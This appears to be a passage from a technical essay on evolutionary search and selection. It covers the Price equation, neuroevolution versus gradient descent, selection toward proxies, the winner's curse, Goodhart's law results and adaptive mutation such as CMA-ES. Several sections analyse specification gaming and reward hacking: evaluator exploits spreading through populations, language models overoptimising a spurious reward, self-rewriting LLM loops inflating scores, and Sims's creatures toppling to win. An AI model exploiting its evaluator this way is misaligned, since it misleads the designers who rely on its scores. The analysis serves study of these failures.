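Here $\boldsymbol\theta$ is a list of parameters, or traits for organisms. The force $\mathbf f$ is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter, and the metric $\mathbf M$ determines how far a given force moves the parameters. The bias $\mathbf b$ covers systematic changes that do not come from the force, and $\boldsymbol\xi$ is noise with an average of zero.

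For natural selection, $\mathbf{Mf}$ is the selection term and the bias is the transmission term. The force is the slope of a regression of fitness on the traits, and the metric is the matrix of the traits' variances and covariances. In the example with four types, fitness rises by 0.4 per unit of the trait and the trait's variance is 1.25, so the selection term is 0.5, as before.

Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, works on a single network instead of a population. It calculates the gradient, the slope of the loss (a measure of the network's error) with respect to each parameter, and moves the parameters a small step downhill. In Frank's scheme, the force is the slope of performance, where performance is the loss with its sign reversed. The metric is one step size for all parameters, and there is no bias. Regularisation, which pulls every parameter toward zero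 regardless of performance, adds a bias similar to the constant push of +0.1.

Even when variation has zero mean, how much each trait varies helps determine the direction of change, which limits how neutral undirected variation can be. Suppose that two uncorrelated traits raise fitness equally, but the first has four times the variance of the second. Selection will then move the first trait four times as far, and it can't move a trait that does not vary at all. Engineers can choose the metric in gradient descent, but in natural selection the metric depends on the variation in the population.

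Frank describes the law as "not an empirical hypothesis" but a way of dividing change into parts. No experiment could refute it, because anything that the force and metric leave out goes into the bias or the noise. The division also involves some choice. Many optimisers use momentum, carrying part of their previous steps into the next one. Frank assigns momentum to the part of the bias that is independent of performance when analysing the simplest version, but to the part related to performance when analysing Adam, a widely used optimiser. In both cases momentum consists of past gradients, so it would have been different if the engineers had trained the network on another loss from the beginning. A bias classed as independent of performance may therefore still get its direction from past selection or training.

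### Blind mutations that follow a gradient

Fitting two methods into one formula doesn't show that they behave alike. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved that blind mutation and gradient descent do, under certain conditions. They considered a single network with parameters $\mathbf x$ and loss $U(\mathbf x)$, and the following procedure:

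1. Add an independent random number to every parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$.
2. If the loss does not rise, keep the mutant.
3. If the loss rises by $\Delta U$, keep the mutant with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta U}$, and otherwise return to the old network.
4. Repeat.

The constant $\beta$ sets how strict the rule is. If $\beta$ is infinite, the program never accepts a worse network. The proof assumes that the mutations are small and that the loss is a fixed function of the parameters, so two evaluations of the same network agree. It makes no assumption about the network's architecture.

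The central step is a symmetry argument. A small mutation $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ changes the loss by about $\boldsymbol\epsilon\cdot\nabla U$, where $\nabla U$ is the gradient. The opposite mutation, $-\boldsymbol\epsilon$, is equally likely, so the proposals average zero. But one member of each pair goes downhill, and the program always accepts it. The other goes uphill, and the program accepts it with a probability of only about $1 - \beta\,\boldsymbol\epsilon\cdot\nabla U$. Averaging over all proposals, the missing uphill moves leave a net step of

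$$\langle\Delta\mathbf x\rangle = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla U$$

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$. To describe individual runs as well as the average, Whitelam and colleagues wrote an equation for how the probability of each parameter setting changes over time and expanded it to second order in $\sigma$. The expansion gives the same downhill drift plus random noise, so runs that start from the same network scatter around the path of gradient descent.

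If $\beta$ is infinite, the average step is instead

$$\langle\Delta\mathbf x\rangle = -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla U}{|\nabla U|}$$

The direction is still that of steepest descent, but the length is about $0.4\sigma$ however steep the slope, because the program accepts every downhill mutation and rejects every uphill one, no matter how small the difference in loss.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the theory by training small networks to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with one hidden layer and 90 parameters, the average of 1,000 evolutionary runs closely followed gradient descent, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, averaging 100 runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. These tests used infinite $\beta$ and mutations small enough that ten proposals corresponded to one step of gradient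 descent. With mutations a thousand times as large, the two no longer matched. In a test with finite $\beta$, individual runs barely resembled gradient descent, although their average did.

The proposals in this procedure do not depend on the loss, but the accepted steps do. With a different loss, the program would draw its mutations from the same distribution, but the network would follow the new gradient. Let $a$ be the probability that the program accepts a mutation $\boldsymbol\epsilon$. The average step is $\mathrm{E}(a\boldsymbol\epsilon)$, which equals $\mathrm{Cov}(a, \boldsymbol\epsilon)$ because $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ averages zero. This covariance is the selection term in the Price equation, so the average step comes entirely from selection.

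The two methods follow the same average path but are not equally efficient. With 7,489 parameters, a typical mutation has a length of about $87\sigma$, but the average progress per proposed mutation is $0.4\sigma$ under the strict rule. Nearly all of each accepted mutation is sideways movement, which cancels out only in the average over many runs. The proof also leaves out much of what evolutionary search can do, such as recombining parents, changing a network's layout or making large jumps. Whitelam and colleagues note that larger mutations can still lead to learning, though no longer by gradient descent.

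### Whether Darwinian evolution needs blind variation

The Price equation holds whether or not variation is blind, but theorists disagree about whether a process with directed variation should be called Darwinian. Gabora and Kauffman (2016) argue that it should not in *Toward an Evolutionary-Predictive Foundation for Creativity*, a commentary on a theory of human creativity. In their view, Darwin's theory explains how selection changes the distribution of randomly generated variants over generations. If people use foresight to come up with good ideas, the ideas that become common may owe their success to the way they arose. In the extreme case, where the variants generated are already the ones selection would favor, "the variation phase has already done the work".

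Gabora and Kauffman accept that biological variation is only approximately random and that Darwinian theory works well enough in biology. They argue that a Darwinian framework is inapplicable to the extent that variation is not blind. They also distinguish Darwinian selection from selection in the everyday sense, such as choosing the best of three ideas. Selection among ideas would be Darwinian if ideas of one type left more "offspring" and so became more common over several generations.

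Godfrey-Smith points out that well-known summaries of natural selection by Darwin and the geneticist Richard Lewontin do not require random variation. Lewontin's requires only variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Selection can therefore operate when new variants "tend in some direction, perhaps even toward useful traits". Godfrey-Smith also treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree, with undirected variation as one of several dimensions, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

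Each side is partly right, as the four-type example helps to show. Suppose that a variation operator gives every parent offspring with a trait value of 3. The mean then rises from 1.5 to 3. In the Price equation, selection accounts for 0.5 of this increase and transmission for 1.0. But the mean would still have risen to 3 if all parents had left the same number of offspring, so selection made no difference to the outcome, as Gabora and Kauffman say of perfectly anticipated selection.

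The selection term is 0.5 in this case because it records which parents had more offspring, even though the offspring all turned out alike. Another way of splitting the same total avoids this:

$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z + \Delta z) + \mathrm{E}(\Delta z)$$

Here the covariance is between a parent's fitness and its offspring's trait, so the selection term is 0 and the variation term is 1.5. Frank (2026) explains in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that splits of this general kind only describe change. Saying what caused the change requires a further assumption about what would have happened if one factor had stayed the same.

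That comparison supports Godfrey-Smith in the case of the constant push. Without selection, the push raises the mean by 0.1. With selection for high values, the mean rises by 0.6, and with selection for low values it falls by 0.4. Variation is directed in all three cases, yet selection contributes as much as it would with blind variation and can reverse the overall result. A lack of heritable differences among the offspring limits selection, and directed variation causes that only if it makes them all alike. Gabora and Kauffman are therefore right that directed variation can leave selection with no differences to act on, but a tendency in the variation does not by itself rule out a selective explanation.

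## Why selection can move toward a proxy even when variation is unbiased

When a program copies a high-scoring candidate, it copies everything heritable about that candidate, including traits that the evaluator never measured. The selection term of the Price equation therefore applies to the intended goal as much as to the score. Let $g$ be how well a candidate meets the intended goal, and let $w$ be its relative fitness, as before. If offspring inherit $g$ accurately, selection changes its average by

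$$\Delta\bar g = \mathrm{Cov}(w, g)$$

The score $s$ matters only through its effect on $w$. If the number of descendants rises in a straight line with the score, with slope $k$, then

$$\Delta\bar g = k\,\mathrm{Cov}(s, g)$$

Variation that leaves the goal $g$ unchanged on average doesn't contribute to its improvement, so $g$ improves only while it covaries with the score. Under other selection rules, such as keeping the top tenth, improvement depends on the covariance between $g$ and the number of descendants.

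Biologists call the first formula the Robertson–Price identity. In *The 'algebra of evolution'*, Hajduk, Walling and colleagues applied it to superb fairy-wrens, 40% of which died in the four weeks between leaving the nest and becoming independent. Heavier nestlings were more likely to survive, so the survivors were heavier on average, whether or not their weight helped them survive. Only the inherited part of such a covariance affects the next generation. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* gives the two-trait version, in which selection on one trait shifts a second trait in proportion to their genetic covariance, even if the second has no effect on survival or reproduction.

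The covariance can change sign as the population moves. Suppose that a search evolves programs that summarise documents, and that each program has an inherited setting $x$, the length of its summaries in hundreds of words. The evaluator counts the facts in a summary, which rise in proportion to length, so $s = x$. Readers find summaries of 500 words most useful, and usefulness is $g = x(10 - x)$. If programs leave descendants in proportion to their scores, one round of selection has these effects on three possible populations:

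| Lengths in the population | Usefulness | Change in average length | Change in average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 16, 21, 24 | +0.22 | +0.89 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 24, 25, 24 | +0.13 | 0 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 24, 21, 16 | +0.10 | −0.38 |

The evaluator is the same in every row, and selection always favours longer summaries. In the first population, length and usefulness have a correlation of 0.99, so a designer who checked the score at the start would have found it excellent. Mutation doesn't cause the reversal. If mutation made $x$ one unit larger or smaller with equal probability, it would leave the average length unchanged and lower usefulness by one point per mutation, on average, at every length.

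### The winner's curse

A score can also mislead when it rises with the goal everywhere. Suppose the score is the goal plus an error, $s = g + e$, where $g$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The program draws 100 independent candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

The score has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winning score at about 3.55. Because $g$ and $e$ vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any given score, so the winner's true value is about 1.77 and the other 1.77 is error. The tendency of the top scorer among many to owe part of its score to luck is called the winner's curse.

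More generally, the goal's share of the winning score is $\mathrm{Var}(g)/(\mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Var}(e))$. If the error had a variance of 4, the winner would score about 5.61, but only 1.12 of that would come from the goal. A less accurate evaluator therefore raises the winning score while lowering how well the winner meets the goal.

Even so, in both cases the winner is much better than the average candidate. The winner's curse does more harm when a program compares new candidates with one that is already good. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) consider a change that lowers performance by one unit when the measurement error has a standard deviation of one unit. The program accepts the change only if the error exceeds one unit, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53 units, so the program records a gain of 0.53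 units when performance has fallen by one unit. If every proposal is equally harmful and the program draws new test items each round, performance declines while each accepted change appears to be an improvement.

Hu and Tang tested such loops with Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 separate items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On one task, classifying bank customers' questions, scores in the 16-item loops rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy changed by −0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Earlier exploratory runs on this task had shown a loss of true accuracy, but chance could explain it, and it did not recur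 in these pre-registered runs. All of these loops reused the same test items in every round. This may limit the steady decline in true accuracy that the theory allows with new items, because instructions that scored well by luck keep their inflated score and are harder to replace.

The curse requires only that the scores contain error and that the highest-scoring candidate is chosen, so it applies to a language model's rewrites even though they are not blind variation. Hu and Tang found that rescoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

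Rescoring works because this kind of error is random, and offspring do not inherit it. If the program fills the next generation with copies of the winner from the first example and rescores them, their scores average 1.77. But if $e$ comes from a lasting feature of the candidate that the evaluator wrongly rewards, such as padding in a summary, the copies score 3.55 again, and later rounds can add more padding. More testing with the same evaluator would reproduce the inflated score, so detecting the error would require a different measurement of the goal.

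### The arithmetic of rare exploits

An exploit is an extreme case of such a lasting error. Suppose that one variant in 1,000 is an exploit. The probability that $n$ independent draws include at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

If each random variant independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an exploit, a designer who inspects 100 variants has a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one, while a search that scores 8,000 has a 99.97% chance of finding one. This is true even if the variation operator does not favour exploits.

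Once found, an exploit can spread quickly. Suppose exploits make up 0.1% of the population and each exploit leaves five times as many copies as any other candidate. The ratio of exploits to the rest then grows fivefold in every generation. Over five generations, the exploits' share of the population rises to 0.5%, 2.4%, 11%, 38% and finally 76%.

If candidates are copied in proportion to their scores, and honest candidates score 1 while exploits score 5, the average score rises from about 1.0 to 4.0 over those five generations. If an honest candidate is worth 1 to the designers and an exploit is worth nothing, the average true value falls from 0.999 to 0.24.

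The first calculation assumes that draws are independent and that the chance of an exploit stays at one in 1,000. In a real search, that chance depends on the parents, and an exploit that needs several unlikely changes at once may never turn up. The second calculation assumes that exploits always pass on their flaw, that mutation creates no new ones, that the fivefold advantage is constant, and that the population is large enough to ignore the chance that exploits die out by luck. If mutation turned half of the exploits' copies into ordinary candidates, exploits would level off at 37.5% of the population and never take over.

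Because exploits are rare, a search can get worse as it gets larger. Suppose that honest candidates' true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the evaluator measures them perfectly. Exploits outscore every honest candidate but are worth 0, no better than average. The program keeps only the top scorer:

| Candidates drawn | Chance of at least one exploit | Winner's average true value | The same without exploits |
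|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 | 3.24 |
| 8,000 | 99.97% | 0.00 | 3.80 |

Selection can move toward a proxy even when the score is mostly accurate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model trained on a learned reward can give three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the third answer earns the highest reward because the reward has a spurious component. Reward and acceptability are still positively correlated across the model's ordinary answers. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the reward and a smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

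Repeated selection has the same effect if each candidate's number of copies is proportional to $e^{cr}$ for some constant $c$. After $t$ generations, a candidate's share has grown in proportion to $e^{ctr}$, so more generations are equivalent to a smaller $\lambda$. Average acceptability rises at first because it is positively correlated with reward. In the long run, the third answer dominates the population and average acceptability falls to 0.4. The covariance between reward and acceptability changes sign during this process, as it did for the summaries.

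### When harder selection stops helping

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Since 2024, several theorists have asked when this is true of a score that equals the goal plus an error. Their answers depend on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, assume that the error is independent of the goal and look only at candidates whose scores exceed a threshold. They then raise the threshold:

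| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Effect on the goal as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | It keeps improving, though its correlation with the score slowly fades |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | It improves, then levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | It improves, then falls back to the average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | It keeps improving, and its correlation with the score approaches 1 |

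The reason is how far candidates overshoot the threshold. A candidate with a low goal value needs a large error to pass. If errors are normally distributed, very large errors are so rare that such a candidate typically only just passes. Better candidates tend to pass by more, so they still tend to score higher. If errors are exponentially distributed, the average overshoot is the same whatever size of error the candidate needed, so the score no longer separates good candidates from bad ones among those that pass.

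If errors follow a power law, the average overshoot grows with the error needed to reach the threshold. Suppose the probability density of an error of size $x$ falls as $x^{-3.5}$ and the threshold is 10. Passing candidates with a goal value of 1 then score 16 on average, while those with a goal value of 0 score about 16.7, so a higher score among passing candidates is a sign of a worse candidate.

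Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the goal's average back to its level without selection. If the error's tail is thin enough and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's average grows without limit. The growth rates that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* help explain the difference. The largest of $n$ draws grows roughly as $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, where $\theta$ is 2 for a normal distribution and below 1 for a heavy-tailed one. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 doubles $\log n$, so the largest value grows by a factor of about 1.4 for a normal distribution and about 4 for one with $\theta = 1/2$. If the goal is normal and the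 error heavy-tailed, extreme scores soon consist almost entirely of error.

These results rely on independence, which real scores often lack. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let a normal goal and a normal error depend on each other. For a high threshold $m$, the average goal among the selected candidates is close to

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\,m$$

Here $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. The numerator is the covariance of goal and score, and the denominator is the variance of the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that the ratio is positive. Without that assumption, the ratio can be negative. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the goal falls by a quarter of a unit for each unit increase in score, even though every tail is thin. In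 a second example, candidates with low goal values tend to have the largest errors, and harder selection drives the goal to its minimum.

Kwa and colleagues also show that selection can stop improving the goal even when the evaluator's error is thin-tailed, if the error depends on the goal. In their example, the goal value is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the evaluator makes errors, with a variance of 4, only on candidates whose goal value lies between −1 and 1. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from those mediocre candidates. Kwa and colleagues say that the selected candidates' average goal value approaches 0 as selection strengthens. The limit should be 1, because candidates near the top of that range need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score, but either way the goal value stops improving.

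The theory therefore identifies when harder selection would be harmful, but it can't establish whether a particular evaluator has the harmful kind of error. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two reward models, networks trained to predict human ratings, and found them mostly consistent with thin tails. If an exploit can raise an evaluator's score almost without limit, that evaluator is closer to the heavy-tailed case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for that case. With a correlation of 0.9 between goal and score, selecting much less than the top half can already be counterproductive, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. By contrast, in the earlier example with independent normal errors, choosing the best of 100 worked well at a correlation of only 0.71.

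El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation algorithm with one adjustable parameter. The score underestimated how strongly past recommendations would shape the user's tastes. Across 100,000 random parameter values, the score and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best parameter value reached 56,539 on the true goal, while the one with the highest score reached only 986. Because the random draws favoured neither the score nor the goal, the loss came entirely from selecting the top scorer.

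A little selection on a proxy may help even if a lot does not. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, however little information about the true reward can go into a proxy, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained ("Goldilocks' Law"). The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, so a designer can't assume that the one in use will be safe under light selection.

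### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulated physical world. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe this work in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand accounts. Each creature had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that drove its joints, and both could evolve. Mutation changed numbers, such as a block's dimensions, by random amounts, and added, removed or reconnected parts at random. Some offspring combined parts of two parents.

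For movement on land, the score was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motions, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, some somersaulting to travel further. A uniform pole that topples without slipping moves its centre by half its height. A 10-metre pole would therefore average half a metre per second over the ten seconds without using any joints, and doubling its height would double its score.

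The mutations did not depend on the objective. Sims used the same mutation procedure to evolve creatures that swam, jumped or followed a light, changing only the score and the surroundings. The procedure did not treat all sizes quite alike, because it changed larger numbers in larger steps, which would have let tall bodies grow or shrink faster than short ones. But the remedy shows that the score was responsible for the tall bodies. Sims let each creature collapse into a stable position before measuring its speed, so height no longer brought an advantage. With the same kinds of mutation, the search then produced creatures that crawled, hopped and pushed themselves along.

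Changing the score doesn't always remove the gap. Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumpers, scoring them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that started nearest the ground. Evolution produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked the foot of the pole into the air as they toppled. They scored almost ten times as high without jumping.

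Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such surprises happen. They believe, though, that digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often when the researchers select for something other than what they intended.

### Genetic drift

A population can also move away from the intended goal by genetic drift, a change in trait frequencies caused by chance alone. Suppose half of a population of 100 candidates carry a trait that has no effect on the score, and the program fills the next generation by copying candidates at random. The trait's expected share is still 50%, but its actual share will typically differ by about 5 percentage points. In a population of 10,000, the typical difference is only half a point. Over many generations, the trait will either disappear or spread to every candidate.

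Drift differs from movement toward a proxy in direction and speed. If researchers repeat a search many times from the same start, drift raises a trait's share in some runs and lowers it in others, with an average change of zero. Selection for a proxy favors the same traits in every run, and its effect is more reliable in a larger population. A single neutral variant in a population of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over by drift. When it does, the takeover takes about 2,000 generations on average, whereas the exploit in the earlier example reached a 76% share in five generations.

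Chance can still eliminate an exploit while it is rare. If each candidate's number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, an exploit that leaves five copies on average has less than a 1% chance of dying out, while one that leaves 1.1 copies on average has about an 82% chance.

A researcher can tell the two processes apart by shuffling the scores among the candidates before each round of selection. Shuffling preserves the unequal numbers of copies but breaks their link to the candidates' traits. This removes selection for a proxy but leaves drift, so any movement that continues in a consistent direction must come from the variation operator.

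Repeated runs alone can mislead, because selection can also spread a trait that doesn't affect the score. If the first exploit happens to contain an unused line of code, copying the exploit spreads that line too, which biologists call hitchhiking. A different unused line might spread in another run, so the direction looks random, as it does under drift, but the line would not have spread so fast without selection.

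## Fixed mutation operators and operators that learn from past selection

Shuffling the scores exposes any tendencies that a variation operator has of its own. Symmetric operators, at least, favour no position and no value. In the full definition by Lehre and Witt (2010), in *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation*, an operator is "unbiased" if it meets two conditions. For mutation, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that parent $x$ produces child $y$, they are

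$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \oplus z \mid x \oplus z) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(y \mid x) = p(\sigma(y) \mid \sigma(x))$$

In the first condition, $\oplus z$ flips the bits at the same set of positions in both parent and child. In the second, $\sigma$ reorders the positions. The conditions must hold for every set of positions and every order.

Lehre and Witt want symmetry for a practical reason, which is that arbitrary choices about how to encode a design should not affect the search. For example, an engineer may write a "high" temperature setting as 0 or as 1, and may store the setting first or last in the string.

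The two conditions leave very little freedom. Take any parent and child, and flip, in both strings, every position where the parent has a one. The parent becomes all zeros, and the child now has ones exactly where it differed from the parent. Reordering the positions can turn any string with three ones into any other string with three ones, while the all-zeros parent stays as it is. All children that differ from the parent in three places must therefore be equally likely, and the same goes for every other distance. So every symmetric mutation is equivalent to a two-step procedure, which Wang, Zheng and Doerr (2021), in *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory*, state as follows:

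1. Draw a number $k$ from some probability distribution.
2. Flip $k$ positions chosen uniformly at random.

Symmetric mutations can differ only in the distribution of $k$. For strings of 100 bits, 101 probabilities describe the operator completely.

Symmetric mutation guarantees that a search doesn't succeed just because its operator happens to favor the target. Suppose a designer picks a hidden string and scores candidates by how many bits they share with it. OneMax is the case where the hidden string is all ones. Doerr, Doerr and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Parameter Choices via Precise Black-Box Analysis*, point out that a search built on symmetric mutation performs identically whatever the hidden string is.

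The guarantee slows the search. A program that flips positions 1 to 100 in order, keeping each flip that raises the score, finds any hidden 100-bit string within 101 evaluations. Symmetric mutation treats all positions alike, so it can't choose to flip a particular one. Doerr and colleagues prove that the best possible search using only such mutations needs about $n\ln n - 0.26n$ evaluations on average for $n$ bits, or roughly 435 for 100 bits.

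### What symmetry does not guarantee

If a mutation operator flips one random bit in a parent with 90 ones and 10 zeros, it removes a one with probability 0.9 and adds one with probability 0.1, so the number of ones falls by 0.8 on average. These probabilities are the same whatever the evaluator rewards, but the flip lowers the score by 0.8 on average if the evaluator counts ones and raises it by 0.8 if the evaluator counts zeros.

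Lehre and Witt compare mutation to drawing balls from an urn. It follows from this comparison that flipping $k$ random bits of an $n$-bit string with $m$ zeros changes the number of ones by $k(2m/n - 1)$ on average, which is zero only if half of the bits are ones. In a neutral chain, a series of mutations in which the program accepts every valid child, the number of ones in a 100-bit string tends toward 50 because far more strings have 50 ones than 90. Its distance from 50 shrinks by an average of 2% with each flip, so a string that starts with 90 ones has about 70 after 34 flips.

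Symmetry doesn't guarantee objective-independence either. Lehre and Witt let the program pick a new symmetric operator at every step based on all earlier scores. Doerr and colleagues' algorithm does this by using the parent's score to choose the number of flips with the largest expected gain. For a given number of evaluations, it gets about 13% closer to the optimum than the best earlier methods of this kind.

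For the parent with 90 ones, the best choice under such a rule is to flip a single bit if the score counts ones, but all 100 bits if it counts zeros, which raises the score from 10 to 90. Both operators are symmetric, yet switching from one score to the other changes every child. A theorem about "unbiased" mutation may therefore apply to mutation that depends heavily on the score.

Some improvements are practically out of reach for symmetric mutation. Suppose a better candidate requires changing 25 bits in the right half of a 100-bit string and none in the left half. Even an operator that always flips exactly 25 bits leaves the left half unchanged only about once in two billion tries. Recombination can do better. *Crossover Can Guarantee Exponential Speed-Ups in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Dang, Opris and Sudholt, 2023) constructs problems that two standard algorithms solve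 in polynomial time with crossover. Without crossover, they need exponential time with any symmetric mutation.

In one of these problems, selection preserves pairs of parents that agree on every bit in the left half and differ on every bit in the right. Uniform crossover, which takes each bit from either parent at random, then keeps the left half and randomizes the right. The bits it is certain to preserve are those on which the parents agree, so they depend on which parents selection kept. The survey *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) reports that if an operator can draw on any number of earlier candidates, requiring symmetry no longer slows the best possible search.

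### Mutation that adjusts itself to success

An operator can also store what selection has favoured in a parameter of its own. The simplest examples start from a fixed operator that Thomas Jansen and Dirk Sudholt analysed in 2010. If the parent has $n_0$ zeros and $n_1$ ones, it flips each zero with probability $1/(2n_0)$ and each one with probability $1/(2n_1)$. For the parent with 90 ones and 10 zeros, these probabilities are 1/180 for each one and 1/20 for each zero. On average, the operator flips half a zero and half a one, so the expected number of ones stays the same, whereas flipping a single random bit lowers it by 0.8.

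This operator is asymmetric, however. If 0 and 1 swapped roles at 40 of the positions that hold ones, the same parent would have 50 of each, and every bit would flip with probability 1/100.

Rajabi and Witt (2020), in *Evolutionary Algorithms with Self-adjusting Asymmetric Mutation*, let the balance between the two kinds of flip vary. Let $r$ be the average number of zeros that a mutation flips, and $1 - r$ the average number of ones. In their experiments the procedure was:

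1. Start with $r = 0.5$.
2. For 50 steps, alternate between $r - 0.1$ and $r + 0.1$, and count how many improvements each setting produces.
3. Move $r$ by 0.1 towards the more successful setting, or in a random direction if they tie, but keep it between 0.2 and 0.8.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The program keeps a single parent throughout and replaces it whenever a child scores at least as well. For strings of 20,000 bits, the average numbers of evaluations needed to find the target were:

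| Mutation operator | Target is all ones | Target is half zeros, half ones |
|---|---|---|
| Each bit flips with the same probability | 499,727 | 498,244 |
| Asymmetric, with $r$ fixed at 0.5 | 29,684 | 502,393 |
| Asymmetric, with $r$ adjusted to success | 14,865 | 503,969 |

Most of the speedup on the all-ones target came from the fixed asymmetry, which involves no learning. It made the search about 17 times as fast because the operator happens to suit targets made almost entirely of one value. Learning then halved the remaining time. On the mixed target, the differences between the three operators were not statistically significant.

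Rajabi and Witt also prove that the self-adjusting version needs between about $\frac{n}{2}/(1-\alpha)$ and $\frac{n}{2}/(1-4\alpha)$ evaluations on average to find the all-ones or all-zeros string, where $\alpha$ is the size of the adjustment (0.1 in the experiments). The fixed version needs at least $n$. The factor of two arises because a random string starts with about $n/2$ wrong bits, and the adjusted operator flips nearly one of them per step instead of half of one.

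However, the proof requires very long rounds of counting. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each round must last more than 1.6 billion steps, and the strings must be longer still. The evidence for a practical speedup therefore comes from the experiments, which used rounds of 50 steps.

Once $r$ has settled around 0.8, the parent with 90 ones gains an average of 0.6 ones per mutation, before any selection. If the program had rewarded zeros from the start, $r$ would have settled around 0.2 and the same parent would lose an average of 0.6 ones per mutation. The operator passes the objective-swap test if the tester holds $r$ fixed, but fails if the tester reruns the earlier rounds under the other score.

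### How CMA-ES learns the shape of its mutations

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, applies the same idea to candidates that are lists of real numbers. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains it in detail. The program doesn't mutate individual parents. It keeps a centre $m$, a step size $\sigma$ and a covariance matrix $C$, which records how much each parameter varies and which parameters vary together. In each generation it draws new candidates around the centre:

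$$x_k = m + \sigma y_k, \qquad y_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

It then scores the candidates, ranks them and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best $\mu$, where $x_i$ is the $i$-th best and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1:

$$m \leftarrow \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i x_i$$

Next, it makes steps like the successful ones more likely. With positive weights only, the rule is

$$C \leftarrow (1 - c_1 - c_\mu)\,C + c_1\,p\,p^{\mathsf T} + c_\mu \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\,y_i y_i^{\mathsf T}$$

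Each term $y_i y_i^{\mathsf T}$ adds variance along the direction of a selected step. The vector $p$ is a running total of the centre's recent moves, so opposing moves cancel out and moves in the same direction accumulate. The constants $c_1$ and $c_\mu$ set how fast old information fades. The full algorithm also uses negative weights to reduce the variance in directions that gave poor results.

Suppose two parameters start with a variance of 1 each and no covariance, and the program learns from a single selected step, $(2, 0)$, with a weight of 0.2. The variance of the first parameter becomes $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.6$, and that of the second becomes 0.8. This nearly doubles the probability density of drawing the step $(2, 0)$ again.

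The step $(-2, 0)$ becomes more likely by the same amount, because $yy^{\mathsf T}$ is the same for a step and its opposite. Mutations around the centre therefore still average zero, however long the program learns. Unlike Rajabi and Witt's operator, which learns a direction, CMA-ES learns only the shape of its mutation distribution, and the direction comes from the movement of the centre.

The last rule sets the step size. The program keeps a second running total, $p_\sigma$, which it rescales so that all directions count equally, and compares its length with the length expected if selection were random:

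$$\ln\sigma \leftarrow \ln\sigma + \frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma}\left(\frac{\lVert p_\sigma\rVert}{\mathrm{E}\lVert\mathcal{N}(0, I)\rVert} - 1\right)$$

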